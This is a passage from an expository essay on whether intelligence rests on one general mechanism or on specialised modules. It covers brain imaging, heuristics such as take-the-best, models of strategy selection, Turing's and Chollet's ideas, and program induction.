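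Kean and colleagues also scanned 29 healthy adults, and one result doesn't fit the idea of a fully general network. Finding rules and solving puzzles made of shapes activated the multiple-demand network, but judging whether a conclusion followed from two premises activated other frontal and parietal regions instead. Deduction is a clear case of abstract thinking, so if the result holds up, "multiple-demand" describes the network more accurately than "general-purpose".

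### What else could the network be doing?

The multiple-demand network might support every hard task without doing the thinking, just as the heart in Yudkowsky's comparison helps with hunting without being specialised for it.

General-purpose machinery in the brain might keep people acting on their goals. *Binet's Error* describes an experiment in which Duncan showed people pairs of letters and digits in rapid succession. They had to read out only the letters on one side, and switch sides when a cue appeared. People who understood and remembered the instructions often failed to follow them. Duncan called this goal neglect, and patients with frontal damage are prone to it. In Kovacs and Conway's theory, keeping a goal in mind is one of the executive processes that affect performance on almost every test.

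Or the network might direct attention to the right part of a task at the right moment. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* reports that extra rules can cause mistakes even when people know that the rules don't apply to the current problem. The problem itself is no harder, so the mistakes come from having too many rules to choose from. On this account, fluid intelligence is largely the ability to break a complicated task into steps and concentrate on one at a time, while more specialised regions carry them out.

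More mundane explanations are also possible. Hard tasks take longer, cause more errors and often require more eye movements. Fedorenko and colleagues could largely rule out eye movements because two of their tasks presented everything at the centre of the screen, but comparing hard and easy versions of a task can't separate reasoning from effort.

All these accounts give the network a function that is useful in almost every domain, so they are closer to the one-mechanism view than to massive modularity. But a mechanism that only holds goals or directs attention needs other mechanisms to carry out the rest of the task. *Task-induced brain activity in aphasic stroke patients* notes that the network does little during well-practised tasks and becomes active for new problems or when a habit no longer works. We would expect this of a programmer faculty, but also of an attention system that is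 no longer needed once a task is well practised.

### Intelligence in the whole brain

Some researchers think general intelligence does not reside in any one brain network. In a 2026 paper, *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome*, Ramsey Wilcox, Aron Barbey and colleagues used scans of 831 young adults to relate *g* to the pattern of connections across the whole brain. They found that many networks contributed. Weak, long-distance connections were important, as were regions well placed to shift the brain from one pattern of activity to another. They concluded that *g* depends on how efficiently the whole brain is organised.

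In late 2024, Jonas Thiele, Kirsten Hilger and colleagues reported related results from 806 adults. They could predict intelligence scores from many different sets of connections spread across the brain, so no single set was essential to the prediction.

This is weaker evidence against a central network than it seems. Scans of healthy people can show which connections predict reasoning ability, but not which ones a person needs in order to reason. Similarly, a town's roads, schools or shops could each be used to predict how rich it is, because all three vary with wealth, but that would not show where the money comes from. Like mental tests, these studies could also miss a network that works equally well in everyone.

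The whole-brain view fits a version of Thomson's idea that tests correlate because they draw on shared parts. *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences* describes 60 adults who did 12 tasks from an intelligence test in a scanner. The brain areas active in any two tasks overlapped by about 80% on average. However, the researchers compared each task with rest, so areas used for seeing the screen and responding would also count towards the overlap.

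### Are the specialised regions inborn?

At least one specialised region must come from learning. In people who can read, a patch on the left underside of the brain responds strongly to written words. Writing is only about 5,000 years old and most people could not read until recently, so natural selection can hardly have produced a region for it. In 2010, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults, including some who had never learned to read and some who had learned only as adults. The patch responded more strongly to writing in better readers, including those who had learned as adults.

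Yet the patch is in much the same place in everyone. Zeynep Saygin and colleagues scanned children at five, before they could read, and again at eight. The connections between brain regions at five predicted where the patch would respond to words at eight. The wiring therefore seems to determine where the patch forms, while learning to read makes it form. So a region can be specialised and in much the same place in everyone without having evolved for its job.

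Faces are a harder case, because our ancestors always had to recognise one another. In 2017, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported on three monkeys that had never seen a face, because their keepers wore welding masks. The monkeys developed regions that responded to hands but none that responded to faces. But in 2020, Apurva Ratan Murty, Kanwisher and colleagues asked people who had been blind from birth to feel 3D-printed faces and other objects. The faces produced a stronger response than the other objects in roughly the place where sighted people have their face region. Humans can therefore develop this response without seeing faces, though the blind participants had presumably touched faces before.

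### The universal learning machine

Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) argues that nearly all mental abilities, from recognising faces to logic, are learned, as reading is. Cannell proposes that the only inborn parts are a general way of learning, a system of rewards, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits. He presents this as the opposite of Cosmides and Tooby's view.

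Part of the argument for general-purpose machinery is that the genome is too small to specify the brain's wiring. By Cannell's figures, the brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of where every connection leads would fill about 460 terabytes. The human genome holds less than one gigabyte, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. The genome therefore can't list every connection, but this doesn't rule out hundreds of inborn specialisations, because short instructions can build specialised equipment. Spiders, for example, spin webs without being taught, and their genomes are no larger than a few gigabytes.

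Cannell's most striking evidence comes from an experiment at MIT, in which researchers operated on newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. Neurons there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do. The researchers also taught ferrets to go one way for a sound and the other way for a light. When a light appeared where only the rewired pathway could detect it, the ferrets reacted to it as a light. Their sight through this pathway was poorer than normal, which Cannell suggests could be due to the surgery. He also cites blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, which they process largely in what would normally be visual cortex.

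In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer reviewed ten famous studies of apparent reorganisation in the brain and argued that they don't show a region gaining a new function. In their view, the brain strengthens abilities and connections that the region already had. For example, after a monkey loses a finger, the brain area for that finger begins to respond to the neighbouring fingers. Researchers thought the neighbouring fingers had taken over the area, but when Makin numbed a finger in human volunteers, she found that its area already carried information about the other fingers. Similarly, the auditory cortex of cats born deaf seems to have switched to vision, but it responds to sound as soon as the cats get a hearing implant.

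This objection is strong against the claim that any part of the cortex can learn any job, but weaker against a milder version of Cannell's view. If auditory cortex can process sight because its existing methods suit both sound and sight, those methods are already fairly general. Makin and Krakauer's argument also concerns how the brain responds to damage or the loss of an input, and learning to read involves neither.

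Injuries to language regions suggest how far the flexibility goes. The adults with aphasia whom Kean and colleagues tested had plenty of healthy cortex left, but it had not restored their language. Babies do much better. In 2022, Elissa Newport and colleagues reported on young people who had suffered a stroke around birth that damaged the left half of the brain, where language usually develops. Their language was good, and it had developed on the right, in the mirror image of its usual place. That location suggests the cortex has inborn preferences, because without them language could have developed anywhere.

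## If a mind is a set of tools, what chooses the right one?

If specialised parts do much of our thinking, something has to select the right one for each task. This problem is easiest to see in the adaptive toolbox, the strongest modern form of the collection view in research on how people judge and decide. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, compare the mind to a mechanic who picks a particular wrench or gauge for each job instead of hitting everything with a large hammer. Many of the tools are heuristics. Some may have evolved, but people learn others or copy them from one another, so the toolbox doesn't depend on massive modularity.

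One such tool helps doctors decide quickly whether a heart attack patient is at high risk. They answer at most three questions instead of weighing up every measurement the hospital takes. If the patient's systolic blood pressure has fallen below 91, the risk is high. If it hasn't, and the patient is under 62.5 years old, the risk is low. For an older patient, the risk is high only if the heart is beating abnormally fast. Todd and Gigerenzer report that the rule classified patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods. They add that a rule of this kind is easy to use but can take a lot of computing to find.

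### Dortmund or Wiesbaden?

The best-known heuristic in the toolbox is take-the-best. Suppose someone has to say which of two German cities, Dortmund or Wiesbaden, has more people. They know three cues, or facts that tend to go with size: being the national capital, having a team in the top football league and being a state capital. Take-the-best goes through the cues in order of validity, which is how often the city with the cue is the larger one when only one of the two cities has it. If the city with a top-league team is larger in 87 of 100 such pairs, the cue's validity is 0.87.

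Neither city is the national capital, so the first cue doesn't separate them. Dortmund has a top team and Wiesbaden doesn't, so the rule picks Dortmund and stops before the third cue, which favours Wiesbaden, the capital of the state of Hesse. The answer is right, since Dortmund is about twice as large. In 2000, the same rule would have wrongly picked Leverkusen, which had a top team, over Dresden, a state capital with about three times as many people.

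Multiple regression, a standard statistical technique, is more thorough because it uses all the cues. It gives each cue the weight that best fits the known cases, then adds up the weighted cues. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared it with take-the-best and two other simple rules on 20 sets of real data. Besides city sizes, the subjects included school dropout rates and the fertility of fish, as Collins notes in *Model complexity*. The researchers fitted each method to part of the data and tested it on the rest. The table shows the average results. Guessing would score 50%.

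| Method | Cues used | Correct on known data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Count the cues for and against | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Use one cue, tried in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression did best on the data it had seen but lost nine points on new data, while take-the-best lost only four. Regression had adjusted its weights to accidents in the sample, which is called overfitting. In *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (2012), Brighton and Gigerenzer relate such results to a trade-off between two sources of error. Bias comes from assumptions that don't fit the world, and variance comes from reacting too strongly to the sample. A simple rule may have more bias but much less variance, and low variance matters most when there are few cases to learn from.

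A rule can also get this benefit without ignoring cues. Simply counting all the cues for and against each city also beat regression on new data. Like the rule that ignores cues, counting avoids estimating precise weights.

Take-the-best also does well when the importance of the cues falls off steeply. If four cues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each cue outweighs all the later ones combined, so adding up the weights always gives the same answer as take-the-best. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the second and third cues together outweigh the first, so take-the-best can give the wrong answer.

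Later tests support the result but weaken the idea that less information is better. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) report that take-the-best nearly always beat more sophisticated methods at comparing cities when it had only a small sample to learn from, and they cite a similar pattern in a comparison with a neural network. But in 2018, Paula Parpart, Bradley Love and colleagues proved that take-the-best and counting are equivalent to regression with infinitely strong prior assumptions. When they tried the full range of weaker assumptions, the intermediate versions did better than both the heuristics and ordinary regression. Giving the less reliable information little weight worked better than discarding it. A person without a computer may still do best with the heuristic, because it takes so little work.

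People do seem to use such rules, though not always. In one experiment that Todd and Gigerenzer cite, 65% of participants made inferences in line with take-the-best. In other experiments, many people used more complex strategies or behaved in ways that were hard to classify. In a commentary on their work, the psychologist Nick Chater suggested that heuristics might describe what people are bad at. He argued that experts' judgements in fields such as medicine are often no better than a regression's predictions, so a simple heuristic may describe them well. But following even a simple story draws on a vast range of knowledge, and people did this far better than any computer program of the time. Todd and Gigerenzer accept that some creative work, such as developing scientific theories, is probably beyond simple heuristics.

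### Choosing the chooser

Take-the-best works well for some problems and badly for others, so a person with several tools needs a way to choose among them. If one general mechanism can recognise any problem and find the right tool for it, much of the intelligence seems to be in that mechanism, which is a general ability. If a specialised tool makes the choice, something has to choose that tool, and so on without end.

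Todd and Gigerenzer acknowledged in 2000 that they had hardly addressed this selection problem. Richard Cooper, another commentator, argued that the gap made their theory impossible to refute, since they could explain any result that didn't fit by saying people had used a different heuristic.

In their reply, Todd and Gigerenzer point out that often only a few tools can be used for a given task. A tool for estimating a number can't pick one of two options, and nobody can use take-the-best without some idea of which cues are most valid. If several tools remain, a simple rule could be to try them in order of past success. They argue that the regress of rules for choosing rules is a problem only for those who insist on finding the best tool, because a fixed rule that is good enough needs no further rule to choose it.

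That stops the regress, but the mind must still work out what kind of problem it faces. With the recognition heuristic, for example, if you have heard of only one of two cities, you guess that it is the larger one. *Cognitive success* objects that this works only if recognised cities are larger more than half the time, which a person can't know in advance. Todd and Gigerenzer answer a similar objection by saying that people need to know only the direction of the link between recognition and size, not its strength. But anyone who knows that recognised cities tend to be larger already knows that the rule is right more than half the time, so the person still needs to get that information from somewhere.

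Fodor raised the same difficulty for modules in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*. A module for detecting cheats should work only on social exchanges. Something must first recognise that a neighbour who borrows a ladder and promises to help with the roof is making an exchange. If one mechanism sorts situations for all the modules, it is more general than any of them. If each module has its own sorter, something must decide what to send to each sorter, and so on. Fodor saw that this chain could end at the sense organs if all exchanges shared a distinctive look or sound, but they don't. He concluded that the mind can't consist entirely of modules.

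In 2005, H. Clark Barrett answered this question by comparing mental modules to enzymes. Each enzyme in a cell bumps into many kinds of molecules but acts only on those that fit, so the cell needs no dispatcher to send molecules to the right enzyme. Modules might likewise all have access to the same pool of information, with each processing only what matches it. This removes the need for a dispatcher, but the ladder and the roof will match a cheat detector only if some earlier process has described them as a benefit and a condition. Barrett can reply that other modules add such descriptions, but then the hard part is explaining how those modules do it.

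### Does one mechanism imitate several tools?

If the mind has no separate tools, nothing has to choose among them. People do use different strategies in different situations. When they know which cues matter most but not which way each one points, they tend to rely on a single cue. When they know which way the cues point but not which matter most, they tend to weight them equally. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes a computer model that makes the same switches, although the researchers did not program any heuristics into it. They trained it on a large number of problems that a language model had generated to resemble those people meet in everyday life.

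So one trained system can produce behaviour that looks like a change of tools. This doesn't show that people have only one system, since separate tools with a good way of choosing among them would produce the same behaviour. People who think the tools are separate offer three main accounts of how the mind chooses.

### Letting the situation decide

On the first account, cues in the surroundings trigger the right behaviour directly. Shakey, an early mobile robot built at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s, instead made an internal model of its surroundings, used the model to plan and then moved. Brooks (1991) writes in *Intelligence Without Reason* that such robots were extremely slow, even in rooms that engineers had prepared for them, and spent most of their computing time on perception and on building the model.

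Rodney Brooks's group at MIT built robots in layers, each connecting a few sensor readings to one kind of action. One of these robots, Herbert, collected drinks cans from offices. When its wheels stopped turning, its arm began to reach, and when something broke a beam between its fingers, its hand closed. No part of Herbert had to decide when to grasp, so its hand would also close on a can that a person put there. If two layers called for different actions, the wiring determined which one took effect. For instance, a signal to stop before hitting something would override a signal to wander.

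This stops the regress because the engineer has made the choice in advance, as natural selection might for an insect. It also avoids Fodor's problem by using only cues that sensors can detect. Brooks argued that most of what people do every day is this kind of routine activity, not planning or problem solving.

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), Kirsh accepted that such systems can do a surprising amount. A person doing a jigsaw puzzle, for example, can just look for the right corner and try pieces, because a correct placement never causes trouble later. But this method works only when the situation contains enough cues and a wrong move does no lasting harm. Someone making tea for guests must remember how many are coming, because nothing in the kitchen shows how many cups to put out, and must arrange the cups so that the tray stays stable on the way to the parlour.

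Kirsh also considered what happens when no existing rule works. A radio repairer who has tried all the usual fixes can reason about how the radio works and test a guess, but a robot with a fixed set of reactions can only try another reaction or give up. Even small changes can make it fail. If its hand responds to the red streak and shiny circle of a cola can, it won't pick up a coffee cup.

A digger wasp called *Sphex* became the standard illustration of this rigidity. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect, and then comes out to pull the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported that one wasp did this forty times. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett made the story famous as an example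 of behaviour that looks intelligent but is purely mechanical.

In 2013, the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the wasp story to its sources and found that it left out contrary evidence. Fabre had also described wasps from another colony that dragged the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions. Later experiments also gave mixed results, and the wasps did not usually repeat the routine endlessly. The wasp is therefore poor evidence that insects respond rigidly to cues. But its flexibility doesn't require a general mechanism for choosing between behaviors, since a trigger that weakens each time it fires would have the same effect.

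### Learning from reward

The second account is that people learn which tool to use from how well each has paid off. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed a theory of this kind in 2006. Each strategy $i$ has a strength $q_i$, and the chance of using it is its share of the total:

$$p_i=\frac{q_i}{q_1+q_2+\dots+q_n}.$$

Each reward a strategy earns adds to its strength. Suppose take-the-best and a strategy of weighing all the cues both start at 10. If take-the-best then earns 15 points and weighing earns 5, their strengths are 25 and 15, and the chance of using take-the-best next time is 25/40, or 62.5%.

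Rieskamp and Otto tested this by having people choose repeatedly between investments. When a single attribute determined which investment was better, people learned within minutes to ignore the others; otherwise, they learned to combine several.

This account also stops the regress, because the chooser only keeps a running total for each tool, and nothing has to choose the chooser. It is general, since it would work for any set of tools and any kind of reward, but it has little intelligence of its own. Someone who thinks the mind is a set of tools can therefore accept a general chooser without conceding that it does most of the thinking. A general chooser is a bigger problem for anyone who holds that every part of the mind is specialised.

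Running totals only identify the tool that works best on average, but people can switch tools from one problem to the next. In a 1988 study, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson gave people choices between gambles and recorded which pay-offs they looked up. People concentrated more on the most likely outcome when it was much more likely than the others, and also when they had only 15 seconds to choose. The types of problem came in random order and nobody learned how their choices had turned out, so reward during the experiment can't explain the switching.

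A mind could keep separate totals for each type of problem, as a 1998 model of children's arithmetic does. But then something has to sort the problems into types, which is Fodor's problem again. And if no existing tool works, a person can only learn from reward to stop using the tools that fail.

### Estimating accuracy and time

The third account replaces running totals with predictions. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, propose that people learn to estimate how well each strategy will do on the problem in front of them and how long it will take. The value of using strategy $s$ is

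$$V(s)=E[U\mid s,\text{problem}]-\gamma\,E[T\mid s,\text{problem}],$$

where $U$ is the pay-off from the result, $T$ is the time the strategy takes, $\gamma$ is the cost of each unit of time and $E$ stands for the expected value. People estimate pay-off and time from a few visible features of the problem, and learn from experience how much each feature matters. They usually choose the strategy with the highest estimated value, but sometimes try one they are less sure of.

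To test this, Lieder and Griffiths taught 100 people two ways of sorting a list of numbers. In cocktail sort, you go back and forth through the list and swap neighbours that are in the wrong order. In merge sort, you combine short sorted lists into longer ones. They had measured how long people take over each comparison and move. If each swap, and each placement of a number in a merged list, counts as one move, a completely reversed list of 64 numbers should take about 17 minutes with cocktail sort and 7 with merge sort. If only one number is out of place, cocktail sort should take about a minute and merge sort still about 7.

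After practising on 11 lists, the participants said which method they would use for new lists, many longer than any they had practised on. They chose merge sort for about 82% of the long, nearly reversed lists, where it was faster, but for only 30% of the long lists nearly in order. Theories based on average reward failed to predict this, because cocktail sort had been faster for most of the practice lists. An older model that groups problems into types came closer to predicting the choices, but only when Lieder and Griffiths supplied types designed for the experiment.

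Whether this stops the regress depends on how much computation the estimates take. Working out the best possible way to think about a problem can take longer than solving it. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* notes that this approach required so much computation that one of its founders eventually gave it up. Lieder and Griffiths avoid most of that computation by using rough estimates that only require adding up a few weighted features, which they think the brain could do in a fraction of a second. The estimator is also fixed, so nothing has to select it.

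However, the researchers supplied the features, all based on the length of the list of numbers and how nearly sorted it was. The model could learn only which of these mattered. Someone facing an unfamiliar problem has to identify the relevant features without being given candidates, and that may be the hardest part. The same chooser also works for sorting, gambling and arithmetic, so this account reintroduces more general-purpose machinery than the other two.

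### When the right tool is missing

Although it still needs a known strategy, the third account deals with new problems better than the others because it can predict how well that strategy will work on them. Lieder and Griffiths show this in a simulation of children learning to add numbers from 1 to 5. A right answer is worth 100 seconds of the child's time. Suppose a child who needs 3 + 5 can recall the answer in half a second but is right only 60% of the time. Recalling it is worth 60 − 0.5 = 59.5 seconds. Counting on from 5 takes three steps of half a second each and is right about 88% of the time, so it is worth 88 − 1.5 = 86.5 seconds, and the child should count. Once practice has made the child's memory 97% reliable, recalling the answer is worth 96.5 seconds and becomes the better choice.

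The simulated children changed strategies in much the same way as real ones. But they started with only two methods, recalling the answer and counting everything on their fingers. The researchers added two shortcuts, including counting on from the larger number. They added one after 90 problems and the other after 95, because children in an earlier study had taken about that long to discover them. Lieder and Griffiths say that explaining such discoveries will take a further theory.

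Todd and Gigerenzer suggest that people build new heuristics by recombining parts of old ones, such as a rule for where to look and a rule for when to stop. Cooper replied that they had not explained what puts the parts together, or what prompts a person to build a new heuristic instead of using an old one.

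## Is there a faculty that writes new mental routines?

A child who adds 2 and 5 by counting out both numbers will eventually start at 5 and count up two more. A faculty that writes new mental routines could explain where the new method comes from.

The idea of such a faculty is about as old as the electronic computer. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing described the cortex of an infant as an "unorganised machine", a network of simple parts with no particular purpose. He thought training might organise it into a universal machine or something like one. A universal machine can do the work of any other computing machine once it has a description of that machine, which is why the same laptop can do arithmetic and play chess.

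Turing also tried to train an unorganised machine. Copeland and Proudfoot discuss several types that he invented, including one that learns from signals he called pleasure and pain. When this machine has no response to a situation, it picks one at random and records it provisionally. Pleasure makes the record permanent, and pain erases it. Turing worked through an example on paper and ended up with a universal machine, but the method disappointed him because it was so unlike teaching a child. He had applied pain for thousands of steps while he worked out how the machine behaved, then used pleasure to fix the responses he wanted, so the machine was in effect storing a program that Turing had written.

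A machine that can run any program may still be unable to write one. In 1950, Turing proposed that language could partly solve this problem. Once a machine had learned through reward and punishment to obey orders, its teacher could give it new routines in words, with far fewer rewards and punishments.

### Improvisation from specialised parts

A male mouse often kills unrelated pups, but mating starts a neural timer that makes it stop a few days before its own young could be born. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (2001), Cosmides and Tooby call this dedicated intelligence, the ability of a system to solve the problems it evolved to solve. They contrast it with improvisational intelligence, which finds solutions to new problems using facts that may be true only here and now.

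Cosmides and Tooby accept that people can improvise, but think that dedicated programs produce a very large share of intelligent human behaviour. They find it deeply puzzling that improvisation evolved, since natural selection builds mechanisms for problems that recur. They tentatively suggest that our ancestors acquired more and more specialised programs, along with a "scope syntax" that controls where each piece of temporary information applies. For example, someone who knows that a bridge is closed until spring must use this fact when planning winter journeys, without concluding that bridges in general are useless. Improvising requires limiting temporary facts to the situations where they apply, but something must still turn those facts into a plan.

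In the comments on Armstrong's *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Kaj Sotala suggested that the closest thing to a general intelligence module might be a "skill acquisition module". It could generate specialised modules for particular domains without being generally intelligent itself. Sotala also thought that people can learn a skill only if its domain maps easily onto one of the kinds of thinking the brain already supports. A person with a few extra kinds of thinking might therefore seem superintelligent.

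### Chollet's measure

Chollet based his 2019 measure of intelligence on the same division between a routine and whatever writes it. In his terms, an "intelligent system" practises a task and produces a "skill program", which then has to handle new situations on its own. In a video game, for example, the skill program plays the new levels. Chollet attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the system that produced it.

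The measure is an average over all the tasks one cares about:

$$I=\underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}\Pr(C)\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right].$$

For each task $T$, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as good enough and $\omega_T$ is how much we value reaching it. $C$ is a course of practice that gets the system to that level, and $\Pr(C)$ is its probability. The core of the measure is the fraction, whose three terms are all relative to the shortest program that does the task well enough.

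The priors, $P$, are the share of that program that the system's built-in knowledge already accounts for. Experience, $E$, is the relevant information the system gets from practice, counting only what is new to it at the time. Generalisation difficulty, $GD$, measures how far the new situations differ from practice. It is how much of the good program is still missing when the shortest program that handles the practice cases perfectly is combined with what the system knew at the start.

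Suppose the shortest good program for a game is 1,000 bits long. A learner starts with 200 bits of it and gets 300 more from practice, so $P=0.2$ and $E=0.3$. If 400 bits are missing in the sense just described, $GD=0.4$ and the learner scores $0.4/0.5=0.8$. A slower learner that starts with the same 200 bits but needs 600 bits from practice to reach the same skill scores $0.4/0.8=0.5$. A system whose developers built in the whole program scores zero, however well it plays, because nothing was missing.

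The simplest rule that fits the data can fail on new cases, so Chollet doesn't equate intelligence with finding it. Suppose a learner is told that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The rule "positive numbers are true" fits both examples but fails if −0.1 is also true. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets −0.1 right.

Like Legg and Hutter's measure, Chollet's can't be calculated exactly, because it depends on finding shortest programs. He offers it as a guide for research, not as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, also treats learning skills efficiently as a sign of intelligence but expresses doubt that this efficiency captures the whole intuitive notion.

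The measure also doesn't specify how the programs get written. It counts information but not computing time, so a system that blindly tried billions of programs could score well if it needed few examples. Chollet notes that one could add time or energy to the formula. The measure doesn't require a separate programmer faculty either. By his definitions, the procedure that trains a neural network is an intelligent system and the trained network is its skill program, so the one-mechanism view fits the formula too.

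In a 2025 talk, Chollet gave a more specific design for a learner that works like a human programmer. It keeps a library of reusable abstractions and combines some of them into a program for each new task. It uses learned intuition to narrow the search to promising combinations, and it adds useful new pieces to the library. The design is for an AI system, but it resembles what people seem to do when they follow instructions.

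### Right the first time

In 2010, Michael Cole, Walter Schneider and colleagues published a study in which people were told, for example, to press with their left index finger if the answer to "Is it sweet?" was the same for both words. Each task combined a rule about what to judge, a rule about how to compare the answers and a rule about which finger to use. With four rules of each kind, there were $4\times4\times4=64$ possible tasks. People practised four of them beforehand, and the other 60 were new to them.

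A task is new only once, so researchers have to pool first attempts at many different tasks. They find that people can often do a new task correctly on the first try. Macaques need weeks or months to learn even to signal when two successive pictures match, which a person can do after hearing one sentence. A bonobo called Kanzi did much better than macaques usually do, correctly carrying out 74% of simple spoken requests, such as putting a ball on some pine needles. A child of two and a half does about as well.

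As with the card game, defenders of the collection view can point out that only the combinations were new. Something still had to combine the three familiar parts correctly within seconds, and a collection of separate skills does not do that by itself.

One finding suggests that people turn an instruction into a routine that can run without further thought, rather than working from the instruction each time, as a general reasoner might on the one-mechanism view. In experiments by Nachshon Meiran and colleagues, people learned a rule for a later task, such as pressing left for a certain letter. Before they had used the rule, the letter appeared on a screen that they could move past only by pressing a key. They were slower when this key was on the right than when it was on the left. The instruction had set up a response that started even when it was unwanted, an effect that *The task novelty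 paradox* calls a "prepared reflex".

Ruge, Schäfer and colleagues (2019), in *Neural representation of newly instructed rule identities during early implementation trials*, scanned people's brains as they followed new, arbitrary rules like "for coffee, press red button". Activity patterns in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, differed between rules from the first time people used them.

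### From an instruction to a habit

ACT-R, a computer model of the mind developed by John Anderson and colleagues, shows how an instruction could become a habit. It has a memory for facts and a set of if–then rules called productions. Each rule takes about 50 milliseconds to run.

Imagine that a new café worker is told to press the blue button for tea. The worker stores this as a fact and already has two general rules:

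- If there is an order and you don't know what to do, try to recall an instruction about it.
- If you have recalled an instruction, carry it out.

When someone orders tea, one rule starts the recall of the instruction. Once the instruction comes to mind, another rule carries it out by pressing the button. If recall takes 500 milliseconds, the whole process takes 600 milliseconds, not counting the movement.

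ACT-R then merges the two rules and builds the recalled fact into the result: if the order is tea, press blue. This new rule needs no recall and takes only 50 milliseconds. It does not take over at once, because ACT-R gives each rule a utility, a running estimate of how well it works, and usually prefers the rule with the highest. A merged rule starts with a utility of zero. Each time the worker goes through the old steps again, its utility moves part of the way towards that of the rule it came from. If that utility is 10 and the step is a fifth of the remaining gap, then after $n$ repetitions

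$$U_n=10\,(1-0.8^n).$$

This gives the merged rule a utility of 2 after one repetition, 6.7 after five and 8.9 after ten. ACT-R adds random variation to the utilities, so it starts to choose the merged rule occasionally. Because that rule is faster, its utility then rises above the old rule's, and ACT-R comes to choose it most of the time.

The worker can now make tea while chatting. But if the manager swaps the buttons, the worker will probably press blue a few more times, because the habit no longer depends on the instruction. The model therefore behaves as the programmer view predicts. Brain scans partly fit this view. In 2010, Hannes Ruge and Uta Wolfensteller found that activity in the frontmost parts of the prefrontal cortex fell within a few repetitions of a new rule, while activity further back rose.

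A person might build a new routine after getting stuck, as happens in Soar, a similar model that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing in the early 1980s. When no rule applies, or several rules conflict, Soar treats the impasse as a new problem. It works on this problem with the knowledge it has, then stores a rule that gives the answer directly next time.

None of these steps requires much intelligence. Recalling an instruction, obeying it and merging two rules would work the same way for almost any task. But the café worker had an easy job, because the manager had already decided what the routine should be.

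### Finding a rule without being told

People can also work out routines from examples, and some psychologists think they do so by searching for a program that would produce the examples. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum tested this idea with handwritten letters from unfamiliar alphabets. Their model treats a letter as a small program for moving a pen, which might draw one stroke and then attach another to its middle. People and the model each saw one example of a letter and had to find the same letter among 20 written by someone else. People were wrong 4.5% of the time and the model 3.3%. The model could also write new examples of a letter that most judges could not tell from human ones.

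The model had already learned from 30 other alphabets how strokes usually look and fit together, and Lake and colleagues had built in the assumption that letters consist of strokes. It wrote new programs quickly, but in a language they had chosen for letters.

Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues used a wider range of problems in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (2024). They invented 100 rules that turn one list of numbers into another, and asked 392 people to predict the results. One rule repeats each number, so 1, 3, 9, 7 becomes 1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7. Nearly everyone discovered it within three examples. Another rule lists the third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers, so 1, 7, 8, 2, 5, 6, 1 becomes 8, 7, 1, 4, 5, 1. About half the participants never worked it out.

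For 54 of the 100 rules, at least half the participants answered correctly by the eighth trial and made no mistakes after that. People who reported no programming experience did almost as well as those who reported a lot, getting 49% of their predictions right compared with 53%.

Like the forager's possible plans, possible programs multiply exponentially as they get longer. Rule and colleagues therefore gave their model operations for editing programs as well as the parts to build them from. For the repeating rule, the model goes through these steps:

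1. It stores the examples as a program that works only for those lists.
2. It breaks each example down. The result for 1, 3, 9, 7 is 1, 1 followed by the result for 3, 9, 7, which is 3, 3 followed by the result for 9, 7, and so on.
3. It lines up these statements, keeps what they have in common and replaces what differs with a variable. The program is now: write the first number twice, then do the same with the rest of the list.

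When the models were allowed 500,000 steps per trial, the editing model and a rival without the editing operations both did about as well as people. With 5,000 steps, the rival did much worse, while the editing model still learned at least 84% as many rules as it had with 500,000. A quarter of human responses took longer than 29.5 seconds. In that time, a person could consider 3,000–6,000 possibilities at 5–10 milliseconds each, but at most 60 if each took half a second or more. The editing model's results were within the human range even with 20 steps per trial.

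The comparison favours the editing model, because the researchers chose most of the problems to suit the kinds of reasoning it could do. Even so, it made no progress on 12 of the rules, all of which require some repeated operation along the list. These included adding up all the numbers, finding the largest and reversing the list, which people got right well over half the time. People must have ways of revising their ideas that the model lacked.

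### Reusing parts in the brain

If people build routines from a library of parts, the brain should use the same part in different tasks. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues looked for such parts in two monkeys (*Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, 2025). The monkeys saw a coloured shape and answered by looking towards a corner of the screen.

| Task | What the monkey judged | Where it looked |
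|---|---|---|
| Shape | Like a bunny or like a T | Upper left or lower right |
| Colour | Red or green | Upper right or lower left |
| Mixed | Red or green | Lower right or upper left |

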